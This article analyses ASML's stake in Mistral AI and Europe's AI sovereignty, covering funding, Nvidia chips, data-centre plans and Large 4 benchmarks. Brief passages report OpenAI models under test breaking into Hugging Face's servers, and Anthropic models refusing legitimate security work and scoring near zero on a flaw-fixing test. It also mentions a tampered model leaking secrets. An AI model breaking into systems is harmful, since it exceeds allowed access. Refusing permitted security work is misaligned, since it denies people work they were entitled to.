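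| Software | Tools trained on ASML's code, agents that review code | Coding tools for thousands of developers |
| Part design | Started by May 2026, no results | More than 12,000 designs explored |
| EUV light source | Nothing specific | More power at the wafer in early tests |

ASML's AI has come closest to raising a customer's output in the EUV light source. The source makes light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser, 60,000 times a second in the latest commercial version. AI helps engineers find good settings for it with less trial and error. In early tests at a customer, this increased the power that reached the wafer, which can let a machine print more wafers per hour. ASML did not publish the size of the increase or mention Mistral in connection with it.

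## How far the deal makes Europe independent in AI

European politicians cared more about what ASML's money might do for Europe than about its engineering. Stephanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, told Reuters in September 2025 that the stake was "a game-changer for Europe" and strengthened its digital sovereignty. She particularly welcomed a European investor's support for a European AI company. A year later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, toured ASML with the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, and brought Mensch along. Macron wrote afterwards that with champions like ASML and Mistral, Europe "masters its technologies and chooses its destiny", according to IO+'s *Macron tours ASML as Europe chases chip sovereignty* (2026). Mensch had been more cautious on the day of the deal, saying that Europe's ambition would count only if the European Commission and national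 governments matched it.

### Running AI and developing it

Europe could be independent in running AI without being independent in developing it. A company controls where its AI runs if the model is on computers that the company or a trusted supplier operates under European law, so that nobody abroad can switch it off. Developing frontier AI without American companies is much harder, because it takes a lot of money, advanced chips, large data centres and people who can use these to build a model as good as the best American ones.

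Control over where AI runs became a practical concern in June 2026. A US export-control directive forced Anthropic to cut customers off from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for almost three weeks, as Nolan reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026). A company running a downloaded model on its own servers would have kept access to it.

Many of Mistral's customers already have this protection. Most run its models in their own data centres or cloud environments, according to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). Customers who use Mistral's servers can choose to have their requests processed in Europe or the US, although some data may go to subcontractors outside the chosen region. Mistral called control over where AI runs "only one part of AI sovereignty".

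### Capital

ASML supplied three quarters of the money in Mistral's 2025 funding round. The €3 billion that Mistral raised in September 2026 came from a wider mix of investors. They included the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up with roughly €5 billion so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, according to TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026). Bpifrance and Luxembourg also put in public money. But Samsung led the round, and many of the other investors, including Nvidia, were American. Most of the individual amounts are undisclosed, so the European share of the round is unknown.

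Mistral's lead investor still came from South Korea, so TNW's claim that the company's capital structure now matches its argument for independence seems generous.

Foreign investors with small stakes cannot take a model away from its users, but they matter more when they want to sell. Venture capital funds usually have to return money to their own investors within about ten years, and they often do this by selling a start-up to a larger company. ASML's 11% stake would not stop an American buyer, but the French government might, because it can block foreign takeovers in sensitive technologies, including AI.

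The amount of money is a bigger problem than its source. Mensch has put the cost of a gigawatt of computing capacity at roughly $50 billion, or about €43 billion, according to TNW's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*. At that price, Mistral's €3 billion round would pay for about 70 megawatts, and the entire Scaleup Europe Fund would pay for about 115. Mistral has raised some €5.9 billion from shareholders since 2023, so it will have to build mostly with loans and its customers' money.

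### Chips

Much of that money will go to Nvidia. Mistral trained its newest model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Its computing service, Mistral Compute, uses 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips at a site in Essonne, south of Paris, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure*. The main alternatives come from other American companies, such as AMD and Google, or from Huawei in China.

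ASML's stake does not give Mistral a supply of chips, because ASML does not own the chips its machines help make or decide who receives them. Nvidia designs its processors in California and pays TSMC in Taiwan to make them, partly with ASML's machines. TSMC allocates its factory capacity, and Nvidia decides who gets the finished processors, within the limits of US export rules.

An EUV lithography machine from ASML would not let Mistral make its own chips, because Mistral has no chip factory. A factory for the most advanced chips costs well over €10 billion and takes years to build, and lithography is only one of many steps in making them. Mistral would also need a processor design and a supply of fast memory. Samsung makes memory and produces chips for other companies, so it is closer to being a chip supplier than ASML is.

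Sten Tamkivi, a partner at the venture capital firm Plural, told Reuters that the deal showed Europe could "make more of our hard assets" to strengthen its sovereignty. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines could in theory serve as a bargaining tool. If Washington stopped Nvidia from selling to Europe, the Dutch government could hold back the machines in return. But it already had this option before ASML invested in Mistral, and using it would also hurt ASML, which makes almost all its sales outside Europe and gets its EUV light sources from its subsidiary Cymer in California.

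Losing access to Nvidia's processors would affect the development of AI in Europe more than its use. Processors already in Europe would still work, so companies could keep running their existing models, but Mistral would struggle to train competitive new ones because its rivals would be moving to faster processors.

### Data centres and European Compute Units

In August 2026 Mistral began selling computing capacity that it had not yet built, through contracts called European Compute Units. They work like this:

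1. A customer commits money for around five years and cannot leave early.
2. Mistral combines the commitments of several customers. They help it decide how much to build and where, and it can use them to raise more money.
3. Mistral builds the data centres and fills them with processors.
4. When the capacity is ready, the customer's commitment turns into access over several years. The customer can spend it on any of the products in Mistral Compute.

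Customers therefore bear the risk that Mistral builds late. TNW noted that Mistral has not published the price, capacity or delivery date of any unit. If the five-year contract term began when the first customers signed, it would end in August 2031, less than two years after Mistral's target date for the full capacity. If it begins at delivery, some customers will be paying well into the 2030s.

The first five customers were ASML, the Spanish travel technology company Amadeus, the French consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts. In Mistral's announcement, Fouquet called Europe's capacity to "develop and run AI on its own terms" one of the most important industrial projects for its future. This was a much stronger endorsement than in 2025, when he described sovereignty as a side benefit.

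ASML is now both an investor in Mistral and a buyer of its future capacity. TNW pointed out that an order from an investor is weaker evidence about the wider market than one from a stranger. ASML's order helps Mistral raise money and grow, which can increase the value of ASML's stake. Caisse des Dépôts is in a similar position because it part-owns Bpifrance, another Mistral shareholder. But ASML also has more to lose than an ordinary customer. If Mistral fails to build the data centres, ASML could lose both the capacity and much of the value of its investment. Its seat on the Strategic Committee should also have given it a better view of the plans than an outsider would have.

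Mistral aims to have about 200 megawatts of data centre capacity by the end of 2027 and up to 1,000 megawatts by 2030. Its first facility, south of Paris, has 44 megawatts and is supported by an $830 million loan. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Mistral's 2027 target for all its sites combined is about a fifth of that. Its 2030 target is slightly more than Colossus 2 had in 2026, but the largest American sites will probably have grown by then.

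Mistral also cannot train models on the share of this capacity that customers are using. The contracts therefore do more to help Europe run AI than to help it develop AI, unless Mistral spends the income on more processors.

American money is also helping to pay for this European capacity. In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to fund Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, the generation after Grace Blackwell, for Mistral's European data centres, without taking shares in the company. The funding gives Mistral processors it might not otherwise afford, but it also makes the expansion partly dependent on one of the American companies whose hold on the market the expansion is meant to weaken. Mistral has discussed a much larger campus of 1.4 gigawatts near Paris with Bpifrance, Nvidia and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates. Mistral (2026) announced in August that it may also use data centres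 in Saudi Arabia owned by the AI company HUMAIN.

### Mistral's newest model

On 29 October 2026, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, its newest and largest model, which it had trained from scratch in its own European data centres. Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, which saves a lot of computing. According to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), much of the model consists of 128 smaller networks, called experts, and each token passes through four of these and one shared expert. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Nolan that the training cluster had a capacity of 10 megawatts, "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

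Large 4 is far behind the best models. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge in its Intelligence Index. The table shows the index results from late October and the score Maier reported for Large 4 in November.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | Closed | 58 |
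| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | Closed | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, US | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | Open since 4 November | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Open | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | Open | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Open | 26 |

The score for Large 4 comes from a slightly later version of the index, so small differences mean little. A preview of the model had scored 38 on an older version, which made it the best model from outside the US and China, according to Downing's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026). Artificial Analysis had since replaced several of the tests, so Large 4's lower score does not mean that the model got worse.

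Mistral also claimed that Large 4 was the best open-weight model built in the West. This probably stopped being true within about a month, when Amazon released the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists scores on the Progress Index, a separate Artificial Analysis scale for comparing models over time. Ergo scored 323, Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, 368. The paper gives no score for Large 4, but Ergo was close to Kimi on this scale, and Kimi was 20 points ahead of Large 4 on the Intelligence Index.

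Large 4 does better in coding. Mistral reported a score of 48% on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3, while using 47% fewer tokens per task. Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well an AI agent uses a computer's command line. GLM-5.3 scored 40% and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Mistral said the 41% score put Large 4 ahead of all other open-weight models. Two days earlier, however, Artificial Analysis had reported 67% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out six days after Mistral's. The two tests may have used different settings, but that seems unlikely to explain a 26-point gap.

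Stock also called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's own chart shows it scoring 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, behind two Chinese open-weight models at 56% and 57%. Large 4 got the highest score of any model on one of the index's tests, which involves reproducing and fixing a real software flaw. However, Maier noted that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on that test because they refused the task.

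Mistral's Large 4 shows that a European company can train a useful model of its size. Three weeks of additional reinforcement learning raised its Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41%, so Mistral may be able to improve it further with more computing power. Large 4 does not show that Mistral can match the leading American companies, or that it could have built the model without American processors.

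### A Chinese model on European servers

Mistral announced in August that it would also host open-weight models from other developers, starting with GLM-5.2 from Z.ai in Beijing. This gives European customers more control over where their AI runs, because they can use a Chinese model under the same regional controls as Mistral's own models. Z.ai cannot withdraw the copy on Mistral's servers.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without limits on use, whereas companies need a separate licence from Mistral to offer Large 4 as a service. A European cloud provider can therefore sell access to GLM-5.2 more freely than to Large 4.

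Hosting GLM-5.2 does not make Europe any more independent in developing AI. If Z.ai stopped publishing its weights, Mistral could keep running and adapting GLM-5.2 but would not get the next version. Stock warned Nolan that future Chinese models might become subject to export controls, and that someone could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. Running the model in Europe makes such leaks easier to prevent but does not reveal whether someone has tampered with the model.

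Where a model comes from can matter less than whether it is available. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models refused much of the work Hugging Face's security team gave them, so the team switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai.

### The Commission's plan and Fouquet's reply

In June 2026, the European Commission proposed measures to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. They aim to increase demand for European-made chips and local cloud services. They also provide for "strategic projects" that could receive state aid and that the Commission would help steer or monitor.

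Sterling reports in *ASML CEO says EU Commission should not try to direct 'strategic projects'* that Fouquet welcomed most of the package but objected to the Commission's role in these projects. Fouquet wrote on LinkedIn that the projects "fundamentally need to respond to the needs of industry" and that companies should propose them. He warned against bureaucracy and praised the Commission's new focus on demand.

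Europe has good reason to find customers before building chip factories. An advanced factory is so expensive that it has to run close to full capacity to pay for itself, and few European companies order the most advanced chips. With European Compute Units, customers likewise commit before Mistral builds. But the units will create demand for Nvidia's processors, which does little for European chipmakers.

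If industry chooses the projects, companies will propose what is profitable for them, and most can buy better American models today. Few would pay extra to keep a European developer going as insurance for everyone else, so governments may have to pay for that. Fouquet also has a commercial interest in the policy, because new European chip factories could buy ASML's machines.

### Whether Europe needs a frontier lab

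The strongest argument for a European frontier lab is the suspension of Anthropic's models in June. Nolan wrote that customers felt the risk of losing access most keenly then. Open weights let a company keep using the model it already has, but they do not guarantee it a better one next year. If American and Chinese developers stopped sharing their best models with Europe, only a European developer could keep supplying better ones.

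The argument against the deal is that Mistral is too far behind for it to be a good use of money. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* described Mistral as clearly outpaced in building language models, especially since the release of Claude Mythos, and suggested that it might find its market elsewhere. Developpez.com's *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* blamed a lack of computing power and funding. Europe can also download models from elsewhere that are not far behind the best. In early December, by Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a level that closed models had first reached 93 days earlier.

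That alternative works only while foreign companies keep publishing their weights, which nothing obliges them to do. Mistral is still developing its own models. Kobie reported in *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* (2026) that Mensch said the money raised in September would go towards "bigger and faster models".

Europe could also support a lab that stays somewhat behind the frontier. Large 4 suggests that this is possible with far less computing power than the leading companies use. Such a lab would keep people in Europe who know how to train large models, and would give customers an alternative if foreign developers cut them off. Its models would be a poor substitute for the best American ones, though, and it would still need Nvidia's processors.
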